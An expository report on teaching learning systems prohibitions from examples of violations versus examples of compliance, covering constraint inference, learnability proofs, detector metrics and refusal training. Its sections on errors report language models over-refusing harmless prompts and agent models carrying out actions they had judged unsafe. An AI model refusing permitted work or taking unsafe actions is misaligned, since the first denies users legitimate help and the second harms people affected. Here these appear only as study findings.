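# Learning prohibitions from examples of violations versus examples of compliance

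## Two ways to show a learner what is forbidden

A developer can teach a machine learning system what it must not do by collecting cases in which somebody broke a rule and labeling them as violations. The alternative is to collect only behavior that kept the rule and let the system infer what is forbidden. Many projects mix the two. The choice determines both what data the developer has to gather and store and how much the system learns about the rule's limits. Researchers have studied the problem in robotics, content moderation and, more recently, the training of language models, mostly without a shared vocabulary.

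A prohibition divides possible behavior, meaning acts together with their circumstances, into an allowed set and a forbidden set. For example, a pharmacy's software assistant must never disclose a patient's record to somebody with no right to it. It may read a list of medicines to the patient but not to the patient's landlord, even though the words are the same. A violation example is a case of forbidden behavior labeled as forbidden, such as a transcript of the assistant reading the list to the landlord, marked as wrong. A compliance example is a case of behavior that keeps the rule, such as a call in which the landlord asked for the list and didn't get it, or one in which a patient asked about her own refill.

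Real boundaries are less regular than the one-line version suggests. The US health privacy rule, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, forbids disclosure by default and then lists exceptions, including disclosure to the patient, for treatment or payment, or under a valid signed authorization. A parent normally stands in for a child, but, state law aside, not for care to which the minor lawfully consented alone. Protection ends fifty years after the patient's death, which no archive of ordinary counter conversations would reveal. *FAQ 535* (2008), guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), allows a pharmacist to give a filled prescription to a friend or relative who comes in and asks for it by the patient's name, even if the patient never told the pharmacist to expect them. That case is very similar to the landlord's, but the disclosure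 is permitted.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of "never" for agents that learn by trial and reward. Each act in each situation carries a cost c, and the agent must keep its expected total cost at or below a threshold ε. If ε is above the minimum, the constraint is soft, so an assistant that leaks one record in a million calls could satisfy it. The constraint is hard when ε is set to the minimum, normally zero, as in the pharmacy rule.

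### The forms the data take

The simplest training data is compliant behavior alone, such as a year of calls handled by a careful pharmacist. Everything in those calls is allowed, but an act that never appears in them may be forbidden or merely rare. A learner could forbid whatever the pharmacist never did, which Liu and colleagues call "a trivial solution", but it would then refuse to speak Portuguese if nobody had phoned in Portuguese that year.

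A learner can get more information from the same archive if it can assume that the pharmacist was pursuing a known goal. Suppose she wants to finish each call quickly, yet on some calls she hangs up and rings back on the number in the patient's file. Answering at once would have been faster, so if she wanted speed, something must have ruled that out. Inferring unknown constraints in this way is called inverse constraint learning. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots, does this by simulating random inputs and keeping every trajectory that meets the known goal better than the demonstrated one. It treats each of these as a violation, since an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have taken it. The method then searches for a constraint that the demonstration satisfies at every step and that each of the better trajectories breaks in at least one step.

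A learner can infer examples of violations from compliant behavior and a known goal, without anyone committing them. These examples are only as reliable as the assumption that the demonstrator pursues the goal optimally. If a pharmacist rings back out of habit, the learner would infer a prohibition that does not exist. Even if the demonstrator is optimal, several rules could explain the behavior. The pharmacist's rule might forbid disclosure to unverified callers, or any disclosure on an incoming call. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single demonstrated path that three different forbidden regions explain equally well. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that accounts for the detour.

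Labeled violations show directly what is forbidden. For the pharmacy, they might be a file of upheld privacy complaints. Alone, they have the opposite weakness, because if every complaint concerns a phone call, a learner may conclude that phone calls are the offense. *World2Rules* (2026), a system that derives logical safety rules for aviation, therefore combines incident and crash reports with records of routine traffic on airport surfaces. The reports identify unsafe configurations, and the routine traffic keeps the rules from forbidding normal operations. The two sources need not cover the same airports or period.

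A contrast pair matches an example of a violation with an example of compliance that differs from it in a single fact. For example, a life-insurance agent asks the pharmacy for a customer's medication history and presents a signed authorization, which is in force in one version and expired last month in the other. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such pairs for software agents, each holding the task and the proposed action fixed while one fact changes the action from safe to unsafe. Clean pairs take some care to make. When two people independently checked 120 of them, 105 passed all five criteria with both checkers. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which builds "safe twins" of adversarial scenarios for agents, also keeps both twins on the same side of the split between training and test data, since a learner that has seen one has nearly seen the other. Both sets are for testing,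 but pairs can also be used for training. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies the idea to images and reports that small harm detectors learn from fewer examples when the examples come in pairs.

Language models are also trained on a hybrid, the refusal example, which pairs a harmful request with a response that declines it. For example, a user asks, "What is my neighbor taking?" and the model replies, "I can't share that." The request shows what is forbidden and the reply follows the rule, without the data ever including the neighbor's medicines. *RISA* (2026), on correcting refusals at the time of use, gives each prompt P a target label s(P), with 1 for refuse and 0 for answer, and training aims to make the model's response match it. If every label were 1, training would reward the model for refusing every request, so the harmless prompts matter as much as the harmful ones.

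### Detectors, agents and writers

The data a learner needs depends on what kind of learner it is. A detector sorts cases that somebody else has produced. An agent chooses acts, and each act determines the situation it faces next. A language model writes text one token at a time, and ordinary training makes it more likely to write the text it was trained on.

In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates detecting violations from avoiding them. They took demonstrations of four tasks by a simulated two-armed robot and counted any joint position outside the demonstrated range as forbidden. A detector for that rule needs only the compliant data, because it just compares each joint position with the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations. They then fine-tuned two large robot-control models on the same demonstrations and tested them in the environments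 the data came from. The robot stayed within the limits on an average of 51.42% of steps with one model and 22.99% with the other.

Those figures probably overstate the danger. In the shoe-placing task, where both models did worst, seven of the twelve joints have a limit at exactly zero, so an arm resting at zero violates the limit if it trembles slightly. The same models still completed about 75% and 83% of their tasks. But even a small breach violates a hard constraint, and the demonstrations alone did not produce agents that obeyed it.

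Part of the reason is that an imitator that errs slightly lands in a situation its examples do not cover, where its next error is likely to be larger. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) shows this with a simulated creature that has to run in a circle without crossing a boundary on either side. A standard learner trained only on safe data could not distinguish between states from which it could stay safe and states from which it could not, and it pursued the reward and crossed a boundary.

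An agent may also fail to act on a distinction that it can draw when asked. Chen and colleagues gave six language models their pairs of safe and unsafe cases, asking once for a verdict on the proposed action and separately for the model to carry on with the task. GLM-4.7-Flash voted to block the action in 0.6% of the safe cases and 59.4% of the unsafe ones, so its verdicts clearly depended on the fact that changed. When it carried on with the task, it took the action in 100% of the safe cases and 98.3% of the unsafe ones. This was the most extreme result, and Qwen3.8-27B kept more than half of its sensitivity, but all six models were less sensitive when acting than when judging. Framing the choice as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in every model, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points, which suggests that some of the missing caution can be recovered without new data. The test covers only the first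 action after the fact appears, not a whole task.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes a similar case about languages with little training text. Its title overstates some of its results, since a classifier had labeled the prompt harmful in 67.8% of a Qwen model's errors but in only 6.3% of a Gemma model's.

A detector can learn from the transcript of the landlord's call to flag it. But a language model that trains on the same transcript as ordinary text gets practice in disclosing records to landlords. The language model needs the label in a form that changes what it writes, such as a refusal in place of the disclosure, or a pair of answers with the leaking one marked as worse.

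### Two ways to be wrong

A learner can err by treating forbidden behavior as allowed (a missed violation) or allowed behavior as forbidden (an over-prohibition, usually called over-refusal in language models). Either error is easy to avoid on its own, since an assistant can prevent all over-prohibitions by answering every question or all missed violations by answering none. The pharmacy could not lawfully refuse every question, because the same privacy rule that forbids most disclosures requires it to give patients their own records on request.

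Any result that gives only one of the two rates is therefore close to worthless. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 openly available language models. These are five of their results on OR-Bench, a test set built around harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe output on toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
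| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe responses to toxic ones (r = −0.032). Airavata, for example, refused two in five harmless prompts and still responded unsafely to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. The unsafe-response rates in the right-hand column are less reliable than the refusal rates, because the AI judges that scored the responses disagreed much more about unsafe output than about refusals.

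Within a single model, the errors do trade off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity more strongly toward refusal increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the push grew stronger. The two findings are compatible because making a model more cautious trades one error for the other, while a model that is better at telling the cases apart can make fewer of both.

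### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each case a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case counts as forbidden. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) explains it as the probability that an anomalous example scores higher than a normal one. For prohibitions, this is the probability that a random forbidden case scores higher than a random allowed one. Suppose two forbidden cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three allowed cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The forbidden case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

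But a pharmacy has to pick a threshold, so the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than AUROC. This is the share of forbidden items the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 5% of allowed items. Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that read the internal activity of the language model LLaMA3-8B. A one-class method, which models safe data and flags whatever is unlike it, reached an AUROC of 0.937, while a supervised detector with labeled harmful examples reached 0.972. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the one-class method caught 45.7% of the unsafe items and the supervised detector caught 90.5%. Even that false-alarm rate would wrongly stop 100 people a day at a pharmacy with 2,000 legitimate daily requests.

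Agents and text generators often produce no score that can be ranked, so they are usually evaluated by rates, such as the share of steps that stay within the limits or the share of harmless prompts they refuse.

### Words that change meaning

The meaning of "positive" varies the most from paper to paper. The 2018 anomaly-detection paper calls the unusual items positive, while *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) call the normal ones positive. *World2Rules* uses the word for violations, and the survey by Liu and colleagues uses it for allowed behavior.

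Swapping which class counts as positive can change results as well as labels. AUROC stays the same if the scores are reversed too, but the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, a common alternative, does not. If unusual items are the positives, it measures the share of normal items flagged when the detector catches 95% of unusual ones. If normal items are the positives, it measures the share of unusual items accepted when 95% of normal ones are accepted, so the one-class detector's 45.7% detection rate would appear as a false positive rate of 54.3%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two versions without explanation.

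"Compliance" is nearly as ambiguous. To a lawyer it means keeping the rule, but in research on refusals it usually means doing what the user asked, so the "harmful compliance" measured by Al Hasan and Biswas is a breach of the rule. From here on, compliance always means keeping the rule, and a model that carries out a harmful request is "fulfilling the request". This report also uses "allowed example" and "forbidden example" instead of "positive" and "negative", whatever terms the original papers use.

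## Proofs about what each kind of example can teach

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied what a learner can infer from one kind of example, starting with grammar. E. Mark Gold's founding 1967 paper was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak. Gold treated a language simply as a set of strings, so his results also apply to prohibitions if we replace "sentence of the language" with "allowed act".

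### Naming the rule

In Gold's model, the learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is true. The list can be infinite but must be countable, meaning the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. The learner can check whether a given candidate allows a given act. Examples arrive one at a time, forever, in any order, but every allowed act must eventually appear. After each example the learner names a rule, and it has identified the rule in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the true one. It can change its answer any finite number of times before that point, and nobody tells it when it has reached it.

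Suppose the pharmacy numbers its patient records 1, 2, 3, ... without end. Either no record is sealed, or every nth record is sealed, for some n of at least 2 that the learner doesn't know. The learner sees only compliance examples, which here are records that the pharmacist lawfully read out.

If the records keep arriving in order with no gaps, the learner must eventually conclude that nothing is sealed, since otherwise it would fail when that is true. Suppose it does so after record 40. The records so far fit "every 41st record is sealed" equally well, so an adversary who chooses the examples can now leave out the multiples of 41 until the learner switches to that rule, as it eventually must because that rule might also be true. The adversary then releases record 41 and anything else it held back, waits for the learner to return to "nothing is sealed", and starts again with a larger number.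 If the learner ever stops switching, it is stuck on a wrong rule. If it never stops, every record is eventually shown, so nothing is sealed, but the learner never settles on that answer.

In this game, a labeled violation limits n to the divisors of the marked record's number. If record 41 is marked as sealed, the only candidate left is "every 41st", because 41 has no other divisor above 1. If record 12 is marked, n could be 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, and seeing records 4 and 6 lawfully read out leaves only 12.

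Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, state Gold's result in a more general form. If a class of candidates includes every finite set and at least one infinite set, no learner can identify all of its members from allowed examples alone. This applies even to the regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

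If the stream covers every possible act and labels each one allowed or forbidden, a learner can identify the rule in any countable class. The learner lists the candidate rules and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one disagrees with it about some act, and is ruled out when that act appears with its label. Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, so the learner eventually stops changing its guess. The same method fails on allowed examples alone because no allowed act contradicts a rule that is too permissive.

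In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from allowed examples. Every candidate needs a tell-tale, which is a finite set T of acts it allows such that no stricter candidate allows all of T. A stricter candidate is one that allows only some of the same acts. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can name that candidate without the risk that a stricter one is true. "Every 12th record is sealed" has a tell-tale, records 2, 3, 4 and 6, because the only stricter candidates seal every 2nd, 3rd, 4th or 6th record, and each of those forbids at least one of the four. "Nothing is sealed" has no tell-tale. For any finite set of records, a rule that seals every nth record, with n larger than every number in the set, is stricter but still allows the whole set. If "Nothing is sealed" were not a candidate, compliance examples would be enough to identify the true rule.

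These results don't show that violations are inherently better to learn from. In the original example, a learner could succeed from violations alone by answering "nothing is sealed" until the first one arrives, then naming the largest number that divides every violation so far. But if the labels are swapped, so that either only every nth record is open or none is, a learner that sees only violations fails in the same way as the learner that saw only compliance in the original example.

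### Acting within a rule without naming it

A pharmacist can follow the privacy rule without being able to state it. Similarly, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed Gold's task so that the learner produces an act at each step instead of naming a rule. The examples, the candidate list and the adversary stay the same. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every act it produces is allowed and new. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list, as long as each candidate allows infinitely many acts.

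At step t, the algorithm takes the first t candidates and discards those that forbid something it has already seen. A remaining candidate is critical if it allows nothing that an earlier remaining candidate forbids. Each critical candidate therefore allows only acts that the previous critical one also allows. The algorithm picks the last critical candidate and produces the first new act that candidate allows.

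This works because each candidate ahead of the true rule that forbids an act the true rule allows is eliminated when that act appears as an example. Only finitely many candidates come before the true rule, so after some point the true rule is critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list then allows only acts that the true rule allows. The algorithm may well be using the wrong rule, but that rule is at least as strict as the true one.

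If the list in the records example starts with "nothing is sealed" and continues with n = 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm ends up acting as if the smallest n not yet ruled out were the true one. If every 5th record is sealed, it settles on 5 once it has seen records 2, 3 and 4. If nothing is sealed, it never settles. It avoids the multiples of 41 for a while, then those of some larger number, which is unnecessary but breaks no rule.

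The same separation between identifying a rule and following it appears with only two candidates, "every record is open" and "only even-numbered records are open". A learner can't determine which is true from any fixed number of even-numbered examples, since an odd-numbered one might come next. But it can comply from the start by opening only even-numbered records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list of candidate rules, there is a number of examples, fixed in advance, after which a learner can keep producing allowed acts forever.

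So in principle, an agent or a writer has an easier job than anything that must draw the boundary. But the task is also easier than most real ones. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that its definition lets the learner leave out parts of the allowed set, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their own algorithm may draw on ever thinner parts of it. A pharmacy's assistant that answered each caller with the opening hours for another future date would satisfy the definition, even though the pharmacy would be breaking the law by never giving patients their records.

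The guarantee also puts no limit on the errors made along the way. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) illustrates this with rules that allow everything except some finite set of acts. Generation in the limit is possible for this class, but an adversary can keep every act the learner proposes out of the examples. By any deadline the learner has proposed only finitely many acts, so the adversary can declare all of them forbidden, making every proposal up to then a violation.

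### Auditing somebody else's behavior

A detector can't fall back on caution in this way, since it has to judge acts it didn't choose. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether a detector can learn to tell if a language model ever makes false statements. Their proofs also apply to prohibitions, with true statements as the allowed acts and false ones as violations.

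Karbasi and colleagues model the detector as an auditor. It receives a stream of allowed acts, as in Gold's model, and can also test whether the assistant under audit would perform any particular act. After each example, it judges whether every act in the assistant's repertoire is allowed. It succeeds if its judgments are all correct from some point on. They prove that an auditor can succeed from allowed examples exactly when a learner could identify the rule from those examples.

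One direction of the proof builds an auditor from an identifier. At step t, the auditor takes the identifier's current rule and checks the first t acts on a master list, raising the alarm if the assistant would perform any act that the rule forbids. Once the identifier has settled on the true rule, the auditor raises no alarm for a compliant assistant, and it raises the alarm for any other assistant as soon as the first t acts include a violation that assistant would commit.

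For the other direction, suppose a working auditor exists. The learner treats each candidate rule as an imaginary assistant that does everything the rule allows, and has the auditor check it. A candidate that wrongly forbids something will eventually conflict with an allowed example. A candidate whose only error is allowing too much never will, but its imaginary assistant commits violations, so the auditor flags it. The learner names the first candidate that passes both tests, and eventually that is the true rule.

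Auditing from compliance alone is therefore impossible wherever identification is impossible, including for the sealed records. An assistant that reads out any record on request breaks the rule only if some records are sealed, and the adversary can keep a learner from determining whether any are.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an incorrect example, though the error doesn't affect the proofs. They take the rules "only multiples of i are allowed", for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and state that no detector exists for them. But the number i alone is a tell-tale for its rule, since any rule in the family that allows i also allows every multiple of i. Lange and colleagues quote a theorem of Angluin's that leads to the same conclusion, because only finitely many of these rules allow any given number.

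Karbasi and colleagues then add labeled errors, so the stream covers every possible act with its correct label. This makes auditing possible for every countable class. The auditor keeps a list of the acts labeled forbidden and raises an alarm if the assistant would perform any of them. A compliant assistant never triggers the alarm, and any violation the assistant would commit eventually appears in the stream labeled forbidden, so the auditor detects it.

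This auditor never uses the allowed examples, or even the list of candidate rules. It also doesn't generalize, so it can't use a transcript of a disclosure to a landlord to recognize a disclosure to an employer. It succeeds only because the formal setup assumes that every possible violation will eventually appear. Karbasi and colleagues present the theorem as support for training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. That reads too much into the theorem, because such training uses a finite number of ratings and depends on the model generalizing from them. They leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs, among other questions.

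### Violations without a guarantee of safety

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* appears to support the opposite conclusion. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) prove that the learner fails even when it is given harmful examples. There are two unknown sets, a target language K and a harmful language H, and the safe acts are those in K but not in H. The learner eventually sees every member of both sets, each labeled with the set it came from. The sets can overlap, so an act first labeled as a member of K may later appear labeled as a member of H.

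Their first theorem is that no learner can identify the safe set in general. In the proof, K contains all the integers. H contains the even numbers from 0 up, plus either all the negative numbers or only those down to some unknown −a. The adversary waits until the learner concludes that no negative number is harmful, then labels −1 as harmful. When the learner concludes that −1 is the only harmful negative, the adversary labels −2 as harmful too. Either the learner eventually gets stuck on a wrong answer, or this goes on forever, in which case all the negatives are harmful and the learner never settles on that answer.

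The learner fails in this proof because it never sees a number that is certified as safe. K contains every number, so the label "member of K" conveys no information, and the learner is effectively working from violations alone, which is Gold's failure with the labels swapped. Anastasopoulos and colleagues instead explain the failure by saying that harmful examples need not include everything outside the safe set. Their model permits such gaps, but this proof has none, since every unsafe number belongs to H and the learner sees all of them.

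This is why the result is compatible with the one on auditing. An auditor can assume that the assistant is compliant until a listed violation proves otherwise, so it changes its verdict at most once. A complete list of violations is enough for that, and the lookup method would work on these integers too. A learner that has to name the safe set needs to know which acts will never appear as violations. In the fully labeled stream of Karbasi and colleagues, an "allowed" label is final, and Gold's method of elimination can use it.

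Anastasopoulos and colleagues also consider producing safe acts, which they argue is at least as hard as identification. They require the learner to signal that it has nothing to offer when the safe set is empty or finite. This is difficult in the swapped version of the records example, where either no record is open or only every nth one is. A run of violations leads the learner toward giving the signal, and an adversary can then withhold the multiples of some large n until the learner withdraws it. Even full descriptions of K and H would not always help, because no program can decide for every such pair whether any safe act remains.

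The task becomes possible if every combination of a candidate K and a candidate H leaves infinitely many safe acts. The learner can then be cautious by taking a small candidate for K and a large one for H, and still have safe acts to choose from. The task is also possible when only finitely many members of K are harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can itself make safe generation intractable.

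### Pairs without labels

In the contrast pairs described earlier, the learner knows which act is the violation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, ask what can still be learned if the learner knows only that one act in each pair is allowed and the other forbidden. Every allowed act has to appear in some pair.

Without labels showing which act in a pair is allowed, a learner may be unable to identify the correct rule. If one candidate rule allows exactly the acts a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and another allows exactly b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, a single allowed example would decide between them. But the unlabeled pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂} and so on fit both candidates, no matter how many the learner sees. Li and colleagues find that, on clean data, a learner can identify strictly fewer classes from unlabeled pairs than from allowed examples.

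Pairs can be more robust to errors in the data, however. Suppose a learner must find the only forbidden act. If a stream of allowed examples may contain one mistake, it could list every act, including the forbidden one, and the learner could not tell which act was forbidden. Every correct pair contains the forbidden act, so a learner that counts how many pairs each act is missing from can find it despite any finite number of incorrect pairs.

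### How many examples it takes

No developer has data like the streams in these proofs. The proofs assume that every act of the relevant kind eventually arrives, that the true rule is on the learner's list, and, except in the work on corrupted pairs, that labels are never wrong. They don't measure how many examples or how much computing time a learner needs. They also ignore similarity between acts, which most practical learning relies on. An impossibility proof of this kind shows that some adversary can defeat any learner, but not that ordinary data would defeat a particular one. A possibility proof may describe a learner that takes too long to be practical.

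In a second tradition, probably approximately correct learning, there is no adversary. Examples are drawn at random, and the goal is to find how many make a serious error unlikely. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant may approve a refill on its own when the daily dose lies between two limits and the number of days since the last fill lies between two others. On a chart of dose against days, the allowed set is a rectangle, but the learner doesn't know where its edges are.

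The learner takes m compliant refills, drawn independently from the usual distribution of compliant refills, and approves only refills inside the smallest rectangle containing them all. That rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner never approves a forbidden refill. It can err only by refusing allowed refills near the edges of the true rectangle.

To bound that error, mark off a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of compliant refills. If at least one example lands in each strip, the learner wrongly refuses at most a share ε. The chance that all m examples miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4). The chance that any of the four strips stays empty is therefore at most 4e^(−εm/4). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of failure δ gives

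m = (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, m is 351. So training on 351 compliant refills, without any examples of violations, gives 95% confidence that the learner will refuse no more than 5% of legitimate refills.

Now suppose the forbidden set is the rectangle, for example a band of doses and dates that suggests resale, and everything outside it is allowed. The learner can draw the smallest rectangle around 351 violations and forbid what falls inside. It never forbids anything allowed, so its only errors are now missed violations. By the same arithmetic, with 95% confidence, it misses at most 5% of violations like those it sampled. Allowed examples alone would be of little use here, because the forbidden rectangle could equally well lie in any of many gaps between them.

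In 1987 B. K. Natarajan identified the property that makes the tightest fit work. Suppose a learner must choose its answer from the class of candidate allowed sets, must never allow a forbidden act, and sees only allowed examples. It can succeed only if the class is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two candidates is itself a candidate. (The class must also not be too rich, which a separate condition takes care of.)

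If two candidates A and B both fit the examples, a learner that must never allow too much can allow only acts that both allow. When the overlap of A and B isn't a candidate, the learner must pick a smaller candidate, so it refuses some acts that A and B both allow. More examples won't help if they all come from the overlap. When the overlap is a candidate, the learner can use it, and more generally it can use the smallest candidate that contains all the examples.

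The intersection of two overlapping rectangles is a rectangle. But the intersection of two regions that each surround a rectangular hole is a region with two holes, or one hole of a more complicated shape, which isn't in the class. The sets of sealed records are also closed under intersection (the multiples of both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12), and the sets of open records are not, which is why violations alone were enough there.

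In practice, examples should come from whichever side of the boundary is simpler. That means collecting violations when a rule bans a narrow offense amid varied ordinary conduct, and compliance when it permits only a narrow procedure. But many real rules are simple on neither side. The health privacy rule has so many exceptions that a tight fit around either kind of example would also cover many cases of the other kind.

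### Adding an unlabeled mixture

A developer often has labeled examples of only one kind, along with many unlabeled cases. The pharmacy, for example, might have a file of upheld complaints and a year of unreviewed calls. Positive-unlabeled learning uses the unlabeled cases in place of labeled examples of the other kind, and some robotics researchers have applied it to learning constraints.

Let π be the share of calls that are violations. Let M be the share of violations that a detector misses, and F the share of allowed calls that it wrongly flags. Its overall error rate is then

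R = πM + (1 − π)F.

The complaint file gives an estimate of M, but without any calls labeled as allowed there is no direct way to measure F. The unsorted calls do show the share q that the detector flags overall. These flags are partly correct detections and partly false alarms, so

q = π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F.

Solving for (1 − π)F and substituting it into the first equation gives

R = 2πM + q − π.

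This estimate of the risk is unbiased if π is right and the complaints are a fair sample of the violations in the calls. Suppose 2% of calls are violations, and the detector misses 10% of those violations and flags 5% of all calls. The formula gives an error rate of 0.004 + 0.05 − 0.02, or 3.4%. Missed violations make up 0.2% of calls, and false alarms make up 3.2%.

The developer can't determine π, called the class prior, from the complaints and unsorted calls without a further assumption, because some of the calls that resemble complaints may be allowed. If the developer believed that 4% of calls were violations, the same detector would appear to have an error rate of 1.8%. At 6%, the estimated number of false alarms would be negative, a sign that something is wrong. The developer could estimate π by manually reviewing a random sample of calls, but that would require labeling some allowed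 calls.

The second condition is just as demanding. If patients complain about disclosures to relatives but never learn about disclosures to insurers, the file understates M, and no value of π will correct it. The same calculation works, with the roles of compliance and violation reversed, for a developer who has verified examples of compliance and an unsorted pile.

### When an absence counts as evidence

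Gold's learner can't conclude anything from an act's absence, since the adversary may present that act later. A Bayesian learner can draw conclusions from the absence if it knows something about how the examples were chosen. It starts with a probability for each candidate rule and multiplies it by the probability of seeing the examples if that rule were true.

Suppose there are 100 possible acts, and one candidate rule forbids nothing while another forbids ten particular acts. Each example of compliance is drawn uniformly from the acts the true rule allows. An example then has probability 1/100 under the first rule and, if it avoids the ten acts, 1/90 under the second. After 30 examples that all avoid the ten, the evidence favors the second rule by (100/90)^30, or about 24 to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. Among rules that fit the examples, the one that allows fewer acts gains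 support with every example. This provides evidence against overly permissive rules, which nothing in Gold's model can contradict.

The ratio depends heavily on the learner having the ten acts in mind beforehand. If the learner's hypothesis is only that some ten acts are forbidden, with every set of ten equally likely, and the 30 examples are all different, the evidence counts slightly against the hypothesis, at about 0.54 to 1. Most sets of ten include at least one act that appeared in the examples, which more than cancels the gain. A suspicion about a specific group of acts, such as disclosures to landlords, has to come from outside the data.

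The assumption of even draws matters as much. If the ten acts would make up 1% of behavior when allowed, 30 examples without any of them favor the prohibition by only (1/0.99)^30, or about 1.35 to 1. Random examples alone aren't enough to avoid Gold's result, and Karbasi and colleagues note that their own impossibility result also holds for randomly generated data. The learner also has to know roughly how often each act would occur if it were allowed. Inverse constraint learning instead uses the demonstrator's goal to predict what she would have done without the rule.

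People seem to infer whether unmentioned acts are allowed from the kind of rules they are taught. The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Shaun Nichols ran experiments in which participants learned a few rules of an unfamiliar system and then judged acts that the rules didn't mention. Participants who had learned prohibitions tended to assume that everything else was allowed, while those who had learned permissions tended to assume that everything else was forbidden. Both assumptions are reasonable if the teacher chose what to mention, because a teacher who lists prohibitions would presumably have listed any others that mattered. Nobody chose the calls in a pharmacy's archive to teach anything, so a learner can't draw the same conclusions from what they leave out.

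## Simulated control tasks with compliant behavior only

Inverse constraint learning usually relies on knowing what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. It suits robotics because the engineer who sets a task usually knows what counts as doing it well, such as taking the shortest path. Most experiments use simulation, where researchers can hide a constraint from the learner and then count how often the learner breaks it.

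### The shortcut that the expert didn't take

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method based on the inference that if a demonstrator is optimal, any path to the goal that scores better on the demonstrator's objective must break a rule. If that path obeys every rule the learner already knows, such as the robot's speed limit and its start and end points, it must break an unknown one.

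Suppose five cells a, b, c, d and e lie in a row on a grid, and a robot can move up, down, left or right. The straight route from a to e takes 4 moves. The expert instead steps up from a, moves four cells to the right along the row above, and steps down to e, which takes 6 moves. Every route from a to e has an even number of moves, so no detour is shorter than this one. The expert stood on a and e, so those cells are allowed, and at least one of b, c and d must be forbidden.

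In a second demonstration, the expert moves from a to b, goes up and over c, comes down on d and continues to e. This route also takes 6 moves, so an optimal expert could choose either one. The second demonstration shows that b and d are allowed, so the learner can conclude by elimination that c is forbidden, without anyone having entered it.

This conclusion holds only if the expert is close to optimal. If the expert might wander, both demonstrations are compatible with a grid on which nothing is forbidden, so they support no conclusion about c.

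To automate the reasoning, Chou and colleagues give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The values along every demonstration must add up to 0, and the values along every path that does better on the task's objective must add up to at least 1. In the example, the first demonstration gives O(b) + O(c) + O(d) ≥ 1, and the second gives O(b) = O(d) = 0. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. If no solution remains when a cell's value is set to 0, that cell must be forbidden.

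Realistic problems have too many paths that score better than the demonstration to list, so the method samples them at random. Changing only a short stretch of the demonstration at a time gives more information because the new path enters fewer new cells, at least one of which must be forbidden. If it enters only one new cell, that cell must be the forbidden one, whereas with fifty it could be any of them.

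Chou and colleagues measured how much these inferred violations narrow down the possible forbidden sets on a 5 × 5 grid. The forbidden area was U-shaped, and the robot could also move diagonally. Before any demonstration, 2^25 (about 34 million) forbidden sets are possible. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also fit the inferred violations |
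|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could distinguish between the last three sets, because two cells remain uncertain and no task has a more efficient path that passes through only one of those cells.

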